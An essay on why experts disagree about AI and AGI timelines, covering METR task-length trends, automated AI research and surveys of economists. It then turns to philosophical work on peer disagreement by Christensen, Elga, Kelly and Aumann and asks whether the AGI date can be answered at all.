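The case for present methods is that they have kept working. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, a 2025 article for the course provider BlueDot Impact, Hastings-Woodhouse cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. She also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, which could barely write a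 coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 was about as large. If that increase improved models so much, another might be enough to reach advanced AI.

Sceptics reply that these trends come from the wrong kind of work. Developers increasingly train AI by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. In most jobs the feedback is late or contradictory, and much of what a worker needs to know isn't written down. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an AI model can write an excellent email but can't follow up on a conversation it knows nothing about. Another reason for doubt is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in 1988 that it is easier to make a computer play draughts at expert level than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. By that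 logic, problems that impress people because few humans can solve them may be the easier ones for AI.

Each side can find support in the evidence from 2026. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If that length kept doubling every four months, AI would be completing tasks that take a person a month (about 167 hours) by the middle of 2027. But METR's tasks are still mostly the tidy kind that the sceptics object to, and Naam found much slower growth on OpenAI's real research work.

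Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. I doubt many sceptics would accept that test, since their own argument implies that AI will succeed at software.

A fairer test would be a month of work in some occupation with poor feedback, which both sides had named in advance.

Continued failure would also support the sceptics' view, but perhaps not for several years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that many people expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, because computing clusters costing $1 trillion are probably near the limit of what the American economy could sustain. If the growth in computing power slows around then and AI still can't do ordinary office work unaided, the case that present methods can produce AGI will be much weaker.

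### Can AI research speed itself up?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree on this point. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement can accept most of what sceptics say about messy work, but answer that AI only has to master AI research, much of which is programming and measurable experiments, and that other abilities would soon follow. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, a company could run many copies of a model that had learned to do research. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one researcher's estimate that there could be millions of automated researchers by 2027, enough to fit years of progress into days.

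The best reply is that the copies' extra thinking would directly improve only algorithms, the instructions for learning from data, while AI progress also depends on data and computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a study which found that the biggest past advances in algorithms needed large increases in computing power to develop and test. A million researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But they might find experiments that need less computing power, or ways to get more out of existing models, and nobody knows how much they could gain that way.

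Forecast dates depend heavily on whether each round of AI self-improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each later round takes half as long as the previous one, ten rounds take just under two years. If each takes 20% longer, because good ideas become harder to find and test, ten rounds take about 26 years. The first round is the same length in both cases, so people who have watched it can still disagree about which case they are in.

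For the same reason, METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate makes a first round more believable but can't settle whether later ones would follow. Better evidence would come from repeating the measurement at several companies and over several generations of models, while separating out the effect of extra computing power. Erdil's doubts would look weak if the speed-up kept growing with little extra computing power, and Kokotajlo's forecast would look weak if progress stayed near twice the historical rate while AI did more and more of the research. The companies are best placed to collect this evidence, but Sarma and colleagues note that competition and worries about regulation may keep them from sharing it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report, which is probably the part most relevant to this question.

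### How fast does ability spread?

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy also depends on how quickly people adopt it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. Shortages of energy, chips and data centres could cause a similar delay for AI.

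Those who expect faster change argue that AI differs from electricity because it could also invent and produce things. More output would then pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and more output. Even Erdil takes this argument seriously. Karger and colleagues report that in 2024 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

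The evidence from the labour market is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, the same economists found that this group's employment was 19% below that of its peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

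Growth figures probably won't settle the disagreement by 2030. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% interval for annual US GDP growth is 1.2% to 5.5%. Across all scenarios, it is 1.0% to 4.0%, so most plausible growth rates fall within both intervals. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI may be a better early sign. It was about 3% in 2024, and the median economist expects 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progress is rapid. But people could use AI for many hours without producing much more.

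Two groups often taken to represent the extremes of this debate have tried to write down what they agree on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In November 2025 they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI may not come this decade, and that AI will probably soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks but may still fail at mundane tasks when it does. They still disagree, mainly about how likely strong AGI is in the next few years. Both sides expect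 the high benchmark scores, so those scores can't do much to settle the disagreement.

### Abilities or economic effects?

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what it will do to the economy. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like those of the LEAP panel, and forecast growth both overall and within each scenario. For growth in the years up to 2030, the variance in the economists' combined forecast divides as follows:

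| Source of variance | Uncertainty within each economist | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How far AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What growth follows | 78.7% | 16.1% |

On this measure, economists' disagreement about effects is more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about abilities. Both disagreements are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty.

Despite the 0.3%, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because they don't expect even rapid progress to change growth much. The median forecast was 3.3% a year with rapid progress and 2.5% overall. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, two economists who are 13 points apart on its probability will differ by only about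 0.13 points in their growth forecasts.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because Karger and colleagues had collected full ranges only for rapid progress and for growth overall. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economic effects. This matters because the economists disagreed more about how likely the slow scenario was than about the rapid one. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different kinds of AI when reading the same scenario, though they think this had little effect.

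Their result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the future of AI rather than about economics. It also seems to conflict with Sacher and colleagues' survey, in which Anthropic's staff and the public differed mainly over what AI will be able to do. All three could be true, but of different groups. Economists share much of their training and many historical examples, so comparisons among them may miss the gap between economists and people at AI companies. In the Chicago survey, the median AI specialist expected growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, while the median economist expected 3.5%.

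### One result, two readings

People can also accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics in their project tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The two groups used different reference classes, meaning the past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand.

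Two people can accept METR's estimate for Anthropic, including its error range, and still disagree about what a doubling of research speed means. Someone who compares AI with earlier programming tools may see another productivity gain, of a kind that has never run out of control, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species may see the first sign that people are losing their place in the process. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in disputes about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast by whether they are about definitions, facts, causes or morals. The disagreement over which comparison fits AI is largely about causes, so agreeing on the facts may not resolve it.

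The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast anything. Modest differences in trust at each step compound quickly. If someone gives each step of a five-step argument a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 59%, compared with 3% if they give each step 50%.

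If an experiment proves one of the steps, the trusting person moves from 59% to 66% and the doubtful one from 3% to 6%. The evidence has doubled the doubtful person's forecast, yet the two are further apart in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, though theory alone had not persuaded them. If nobody has found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried, but the sceptics' views would change less because most of them never expected such abilities to be found.

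Rosenberg and colleagues think reasoning may not explain all of this disagreement. Some of it may come from motivated thinking, which financial interests could strengthen in some experts, or from worldviews that people find hard to put into words. They also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They suspect that this is mostly sensible, because if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something surprising.

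### Misjudging colleagues

People can follow their peers only if they know what those peers think. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked participants how likely such systems are to exist by 2040, then asked them to guess the median answer in their own field. The 18 experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average. The actual median was 50%, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01).

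Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics did better, guessing 33% when their median was 35%. Seven professional forecasters erred in the opposite direction, guessing 30% when their median was 15%, though seven people are too few to show much.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too cautious. People may avoid mentioning early dates at work, which would make those dates seem rarer than they are. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, so the experts may have judged their field correctly and misjudged only who would reply. The question was also about consciousness, so experts may be better at guessing their colleagues' dates for AGI. But if researchers do keep quiet about early dates, the mistake could sustain itself, because each one's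 silence makes the others think their own early dates are unusual.

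## What does a lasting split among peers show, and what does it not show?

Researchers who misjudge what their colleagues believe can't take those beliefs into account properly. Even those who know their colleagues' views must decide whether to change their own. Erdil, for example, puts the probability of one event at about 20%, Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, and each knows the other's figure. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, and they usually start from cases much simpler than AI.

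### Two answers to one sum

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. He works out in his head that each of them owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should lower his confidence in $43 until he considers the two answers about equally likely. Moving towards a peer's view like this is called conciliation.

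Christensen thinks people should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Someone who gets $43 can't use that sum to show that the friend slipped, because the friend can say the same about $45. Suppose two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If asked beforehand, both should have said that they were equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement. They already knew that each would have a convincing argument, so having one now is no reason to change that answer.

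Nobody has to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen would keep his $43, because one person's share can't exceed the total. Checking that is much harder to get wrong than mental arithmetic, and the friend apparently hasn't done it. High confidence alone wouldn't justify keeping his answer. Someone may be 99.9999% sure that a friend's lottery ticket lost, because the odds were a million to one and he has added up the numbers on it himself. He should still become much less sure if the friend adds them up and gets the winning total.

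### Equal weight and its critics

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, when someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should be what it would have been before you thought the question through, adjusted for what you have since learned about the circumstances. If the other person is your peer, that is 50%. If your friend can't think straight in the heat, and you would have been 80% sure beforehand that she would be the one mistaken in any disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80% sure she is mistaken when one happens.

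Elga's main argument is about two friends who start out considering each other equally good judges of horse races. They judge a long series of races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% sure that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, which would be strong evidence that she is the better judge. Elga thinks it is absurd that she could learn this just by comparing her answers with her friend's.

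Those who defend steadfastness, the position that rejects conciliation, do so in several ways. Some give extra weight to their own judgement because it is the one they have to rely on. Others say that whoever actually judged the evidence correctly may hold firm. A more tolerant argument is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence, so neither person has made a mistake. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives a diagnosis 65% and the other 35%, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. If the first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, it is hard to see how he could order it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's view just as well.

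Steadfast philosophers also worry that giving equal weight to all clever, informed people would leave us with few convictions, because such people disagree about almost everything in politics, morality and philosophy. Elga replies that people in these disputes rarely count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those other questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even without considering her own reasoning about it.

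The same may be true of AI forecasters. A person who thinks a colleague has misjudged past trends, the supply of chips and the difficulty of office work may not consider that colleague a peer on timelines. Both could follow Elga's rule perfectly and never move closer, so a lasting split doesn't show that anybody is being stubborn. But this way of judging who is a peer makes it easy to dismiss opponents. If all the related disagreements come from one difference in outlook, each side is counting one dispute as several separate pieces of evidence against the other.

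In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that Elga's equal weight view ignores the evidence people were disagreeing about. Suppose two peers have the same evidence for a hypothesis, and one gives it 80% and the other 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%. But if the evidence supports 20%, it seems odd that the peer who judged it correctly should move as far as the one who didn't. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. On the equal weight view they should settle on 80%, even though both misjudged the evidence.

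Kelly proposes the total evidence view instead. What people should believe depends on both the original evidence and "higher-order" evidence about how well they are likely to have judged it. A mathematician who has found a sound proof should become less confident if several colleagues independently call it unsound, even though they are wrong, but she shouldn't become as doubtful as they are, because she still has the proof. As more peers independently give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until the original evidence makes almost no difference.

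This seems more accurate about what the evidence supports, but it is harder to apply, because a mathematician with a faulty proof may feel just as sure as one with a sound proof, and would be just as inclined to think that she is the one entitled to hold firm.

### Conciliation about conciliation

Another problem for conciliation is that many good philosophers reject it. Someone who gave their views equal weight would become less confident in conciliation, and might end up with little reason to practise it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes any rule that people should conciliate on every subject. He still thinks they should conciliate on most subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

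Elga defends this exception, which looks convenient, by imagining that *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates products, has rated itself the best consumer magazine. A reader complains that the editors are biased, but they can't consistently recommend one toaster while telling readers to trust a rival magazine that recommends another. Anyone who gives advice has to treat it as good advice, and Elga thinks the same is true of a rule for handling disagreement.

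Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that Elga's defence fails, and Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that the problem is probably permanent. Christensen has tried to follow his own advice. He told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is much less confident in conciliation than he would be if all excellent epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accepted it, though he suspects he is still slightly more confident than it allows.

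### When honest people can't agree to disagree

There is also a mathematical argument that peers shouldn't keep disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and then update on different information. He proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

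A card game based on one of Aumann's examples shows why it isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. A dealer puts one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, face down. Ruth and Sam estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The dealer tells Ruth whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and tells Sam only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules.

The card is the 1. Ruth knows it is the 1 or the 2, so her estimate is one in two. Sam has only ruled out the 4, so his is one in three. Each can work out the other's estimate, and the estimates still differ. But Sam can't be sure that Ruth knows his estimate, because for all he knows the card is the 3, and then she would think it might be the 4.

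Then Sam announces his estimate, which makes it common knowledge that the card isn't the 4. Ruth repeats her estimate of 50%. If the card were the 3, she would now have said zero, so Sam learns that it must be the 1 or the 2. He moves to 50% as well, although neither of them has said what the dealer told them.

The proof is short. If Ruth's estimate is common knowledge, she would have reached the same estimate from any private information consistent with what is common knowledge. The average over all those possibilities is therefore that same estimate, and it is also the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Sam. Because they started with the same prior, their estimates must be equal.

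AI experts don't meet these conditions. The sceptics and the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project started from different reference classes, which looks much like having different priors. Experts' views don't seem to be common knowledge either, judging by the AI experts who underestimated their field's median forecast for digital minds. People also have to trust what others say, which is harder when someone like Hassabis admits to choosing urgent language for effect. Aumann pointed out that people may suspect each other of systematic bias, or ignore information they find unpleasant.

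Even the stated conditions aren't quite enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman finds four further assumptions in the proof, including that both people know which prior they share and that this is common knowledge. He shows that weakening any one of the four allows people with the same prior to openly disagree. He takes it as given that scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, can disagree without being irrational.

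If Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree, at least one of the conditions of Aumann's theorem has failed. The theorem doesn't show which, so it is not a reason to accuse either of them of dishonesty.

### Weighing two camps from outside

Most of the philosophy of peer disagreement is about people who have already reached a conclusion and must decide whether to keep it. An outsider hasn't judged the evidence herself, so she can't give her own judgement extra weight or hold firm on the grounds that she judged correctly. She also meets Christensen's requirement automatically, since she has no reasoning about the disputed question to set aside.

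The disagreement between Elga and Kelly hardly matters to someone who can't see the original evidence. Kelly describes a third person who knows only that, of two equally well-informed people, one gives a hypothesis 20% and the other 80%. If she has no other relevant evidence, he thinks 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer. Elga's rule also gives 50%. The objection that splitting the difference throws away the original evidence doesn't apply to her, because she never had it.

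Outsiders usually defer to experts, but this doesn't work when the experts disagree. Elga describes deferring completely to a weather forecaster, so that when she says 60%, he believes 60%, though he would stop if she predicted something absurd. Nobody can defer to both Kokotajlo and Erdil in this way. The outsider needs some view of how much weight each deserves, and real outsiders usually know a little more than Kelly's third person does. For example, they may know who has seen unreleased systems or who has something to sell.

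An outsider can also lose the advantage of being neutral if a persuasive essay by one side leaves her feeling that she has a view worth defending. She has only borrowed that side's reasoning, so she shouldn't count her agreement as another expert opinion in its favour.

### What the split does show

A lasting split shows that the evidence the experts share does not compel one answer. A calculator can settle a disagreement over a restaurant bill, but AI forecasters have nothing comparable, and eight weeks of organised argument did not settle theirs. This conclusion covers only shared evidence, and people inside the companies have seen things that others haven't.

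A lasting split among peers doesn't show that several answers are equally good. Some philosophers accept the "uniqueness thesis", on which any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. Kelly thinks this is false, while Christensen assumes it for most of his argument. If the thesis is true, experts who give different probabilities on the same evidence can't all have judged that evidence correctly. An outsider can't tell from the split alone whether the evidence allows several answers or supports one that many experts have missed.

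A split also limits how many of the experts can be close to the truth. Suppose ten experts forecast when AGI will arrive, and two choose each of five date ranges that don't overlap. At most two of them are right, and none are if AGI arrives outside all five ranges. An expert picked at random therefore has at most a one in five chance of being right. This limit holds however clever the experts are, and you can work it out without knowing anything about AI.

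In Cybernews's October poll of 103 researchers, the most popular reported answer, that AGI will arrive within two years, got 24.3% of the votes. Those who chose none of the four reported answers would make up only about 30% even if they all agreed with each other. So around 70% or more of these researchers gave a wrong answer, assuming the definition of AGI is clear enough for there to be a right one.

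The limit is harder to apply to forecasters who give probabilities, because the same date can be consistent with both Kokotajlo's curve and Erdil's. But two probabilities that are far apart can't both be close to the one the evidence supports. If one person says 50% and another says 20%, at least one of them is off by 15 points or more.

Larger groups can be wrong by more. When the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of its members gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. If the evidence supports a figure below about 55%, everyone in the top quarter is more than 25 points too high. If it supports a higher figure, everyone in the bottom quarter is more than 25 points too low. So at least a quarter of the panel must be wrong by more than 25 points, though nobody can yet tell which quarter.

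A lasting split among peers limits how confident we can be about the question that divides them. It doesn't show that they are generally unreliable, since two excellent accountants can disagree about a single entry and be right about everything else.

### Does someone have to be miscalibrated?

Two forecasters can give very different probabilities even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town. One forecaster always says 50%. Her colleague, who has radar, says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the others. If it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second, both are perfectly calibrated, though they differ by 40 points every day.

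His forecasts are more useful than hers, but even two equally good forecasters can disagree sharply. If she had her own instrument, as accurate as the radar but with unrelated errors, both forecasters would be calibrated and equally accurate. Yet on about 18% of mornings, one would give a 90% chance of rain and the other 10%, and it would rain on half of those days.

This can also happen when forecasters share the same information. The forecaster who always says 50% would still be calibrated if she could see the radar and chose to ignore it.

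The tempting conclusion is partly true, however. On the mornings when the radar forecaster says 90% and his colleague says 50%, it can't rain both 90% and 50% of the time, so with enough such mornings, anyone could see whose number to trust when they disagree in that way. AGI forecasts can't be tested like this, because AGI arrives only once. Kokotajlo and Erdil may both prove well calibrated over a lifetime of forecasts, even if one of them is badly wrong about AGI.

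### Why the answer may not be in the middle

A disagreement does not show that the truth lies between the two sides, though many people assume it does. In the restaurant case, Christensen recommends giving $43 and $45 roughly equal credence, but neither sum is a reason to believe $44. That is probably the least sensible answer, because someone has made a mistake in arithmetic and correcting it would probably give $43 or $45.

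Choosing the middle makes more sense when both sides are measuring the same thing with small errors. In Kelly's example, two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, so 70 is a reasonable guess. AI timelines could resemble either case. If the date depends mainly on one question, such as whether present methods are enough, AGI may come soon or much later, and a date halfway between may be less likely than either.

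The midpoint between two probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose two experts share a prior of 10% for some event, then study separate evidence. One finds strong support for the event and rises to 90%, while the other finds nothing relevant and stays at 10%. Once they combine their evidence, both should be at 90%, rather than the average of 50%, because the second expert found no evidence against the event.

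This is easier to see with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The first expert's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 81. The second expert's odds haven't changed, so her evidence has multiplied them by 1. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication:

combined odds = 1/9 × 81 × 1 = 9, or 90%

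"Independent" here means that once we know whether the event happens, learning one expert's evidence wouldn't help us predict the other's. With the same two forecasts but a different starting point, the result can be completely different:

| Shared prior | Effect of evidence on the odds: expert now at 90% | Effect of evidence on the odds: expert now at 10% | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
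| 10% | × 81 | × 1 | 90% |
| 50% | × 9 | × 1/9 | 50% |
| 90% | × 1 | × 1/81 | 10% |

An outsider who hears two experts forecast 90% and 10% can't combine the forecasts properly without knowing what the experts believed at the start. The right answer can be outside the range of their forecasts. If both experts had started at 10% and reached 30% through independent evidence, their combined probability would be about 62%, because each expert's evidence is a reason to raise the other's estimate.

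The calculation would be badly wrong if the experts had seen the same evidence, since it would count that evidence twice. If the expert at 10% has already studied everything that persuaded the one at 90%, her low figure reflects a different judgement of that evidence rather than a failure to find any, and averaging the two figures makes more sense. AI forecasters fall between these cases. They read many of the same papers and benchmark results, but some also have private information from laboratories or experience of particular industries.

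### When the camps are unequal

Kelly's third person can reasonably settle on 50% because she knows nothing that favours either side. Her figure doesn't show that the two camps are equally likely to be right, and any relevant information could change it, as hot weather does in Elga's example. Even without such information, 50% would be too high for each camp if both could be wrong. For example, one group may expect AGI by 2030 and another after 2060, but it could arrive in 2045.

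Camps may also differ in size. Kelly describes a world with two theists and one atheist, all peers. If everyone became agnostic, the atheist's opinion would count for as much as both theists' together. The equal weight view applies to individual people, so two camps of different sizes shouldn't automatically get equal weight. Elga accepts that if 99 peers independently reach one answer and you reach another, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

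How much weight a majority deserves depends on whether its members formed their views independently. Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and seven say yes and three say no. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand and the experts all worked independently, the chance that the answer is yes is about 84%. But if six of the seven adopted the seventh's view and added nothing to it, there are only four independent opinions, one for yes and three for no. The chance of yes then falls to about 31%, so the larger camp is less likely to be right than the smaller one.

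Nobody has counted how many independent opinions AI forecasters hold. People at the same company use the same internal tools and hear the same arguments, while superforecasters may share habits that make them slow to expect dramatic change. Counting each forecaster as one opinion is therefore a poor guide, and so is counting each camp as one.

You can't tell from the experts' confidence how much evidence they have, either. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value equally likely at first. Someone who has seen one head should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three, and someone who has seen one tail should put it at one in three. If they know that each has seen a single toss, they should agree on 50%. But someone who has seen three heads in four tosses should also say two in three, and so should someone who has seen 67 heads in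 100, which is much stronger evidence.

Suppose the person who says two in three has seen those 100 tosses, and the person who says one in three has seen only one other toss. Given all 101 tosses, the chance of heads is about 66%. The second person's one toss barely changes the combined forecast, although her own forecast is just as far from 50% as the first person's. An outsider would therefore learn more by asking the two how much they have seen than by asking how sure they are.

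### Disputed events can be close

Disagreement among experts about AGI doesn't show that it is a long way off or unlikely to happen. Disagreement would be a reason to doubt some events, such as an eclipse tomorrow, because astronomers can predict eclipses precisely and it would be very odd for them to disagree. But AGI has no warning sign that everyone recognises. In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of researchers said it already exists, so people can dispute an event that, on some definitions, has already happened.

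Disagreement also doesn't make an event improbable. If half the experts say 60% and the other half say 95%, they disagree a lot, but all of them think the event is more likely than not. Even unanimous rejection can be wrong. In Kelly's example, a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture, but her colleagues all call the proof unsound and consider the conjecture an open question. An outsider who can't check the proof should doubt it too, even though the conjecture is true.

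A wide spread of dates usually includes some early ones, which is part of Ord's case for broad timelines. To dismiss the early dates, an outsider needs a reason to give almost no weight to the people who expect them. Suppose she gives a quarter of the weight to forecasters who put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 50%, and the rest to forecasters who put it at zero. Her weighted average is still 12.5%. If the second group says 20%, as Erdil did, the average rises to 27.5%.

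## Is the question unanswered or unanswerable?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and still disagree about when it will come. The question may be only unanswered, meaning that decisive evidence is still missing, rather than unanswerable, meaning that no such evidence can be had. More research or a few years' wait may settle an unanswered question, but would be wasted on an unanswerable one.

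### What can stand in the way of an answer

Sometimes a question is unanswerable because its wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a prediction from 1964 that by 2000 there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Even with more evidence about the machines of 2000, nobody could mark it right or wrong, because it doesn't say whether a program that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count.

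One way to make a vague question answerable is to name a judge. Metaculus once asked whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction. It named two people to decide, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. LEAP's question about AGI similarly makes its expert panel the judge, so the experts are partly forecasting each other's opinions.

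Vague terms rarely make a question completely unanswerable. The Forethought essay uses Ord's example of hikers who can't agree on when they entered a cloud but all agree, some hours later, that they are above it. Similarly, people may never agree on which year AGI arrived but still agree that it came after 2020 and before 2050.

Other answers exist but are expensive to obtain or held privately. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their work when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Surveying the programmers would have been cheaper but would have given the wrong answer. Sarma and colleagues think the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research are AI companies' internal productivity figures and records of who changed which code.

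Some questions can't be settled until the event happens. Nobody can find out on Thursday which of two evenly matched teams will win on Saturday. Ord thinks the uncertainty about transformative AI is also very unlikely to go away until the changes arrive.

A forecast can also change the outcome. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and chip companies then planned around that rate because anyone who fell behind it would lose business. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and talent, or provoke regulation that delays AGI.

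A forecast that changes the outcome can still be accurate. In an invented example, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if the published forecast is 0%, and each 10 points added to the forecast worry governments enough to lower that chance by 4 points. A published forecast of 43% would be accurate, because it would lower the chance by about 17 points, from 60% to 43%.

Now suppose that governments will ban the research if the published figure is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. The chance of AGI is 80% without a ban and 10% with one. Publishing a figure above 50% therefore makes the true chance 10%, while publishing any other figure leaves it at 80%. No published figure can be right, although an unpublished one can be.

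Finally, some questions can't be answered because no evidence could bear on them. Julius Caesar presumably ate something on the morning of his tenth birthday, but almost certainly no trace of it survives. Proving that a question belongs in this group is hard because it requires ruling out every method anyone might later invent.

### Where three AI questions fall

Most real questions face several of these obstacles at once:

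| Obstacle | Date of a named benchmark score | Date of AGI | Chance that AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Slight, if the question fixes the test conditions | Serious near the threshold | Slight |
| Costly or private evidence | Scores of unreleased models | Pace of research inside companies | Results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Evidence that comes only with the event | Little, since earlier scores show a trend | Probably a lot | The outcome itself, with nobody left to record it |
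| Forecast alters the outcome | Developers may train for the test | Investment and regulation | Warnings may lead to precautions |
| No possible evidence | No | Not for the date, but perhaps for the right probability | Perhaps for the right probability |

The benchmark question is the easiest to settle. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when researchers introduced the test in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so anyone who had forecast when AI would pass 85% found out within three years whether they were right. A good question still needs to specify which version of a model counts and who runs the test. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model, different from the one it released, on a public leaderboard.

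If AGI arrives, its date will probably become known, give or take some argument over definitions. But the outcome may not show what probability is right to assign today. For example, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that 20% and 50% are equally likely to be the right figure. If the explosion happens, she should become about 71% confident in the higher figure, because the outcome was 2.5 times as likely under it. If it doesn't happen, she should become about 62% confident in the lower one. Either way, she would still be quite unsure who had judged the evidence better.

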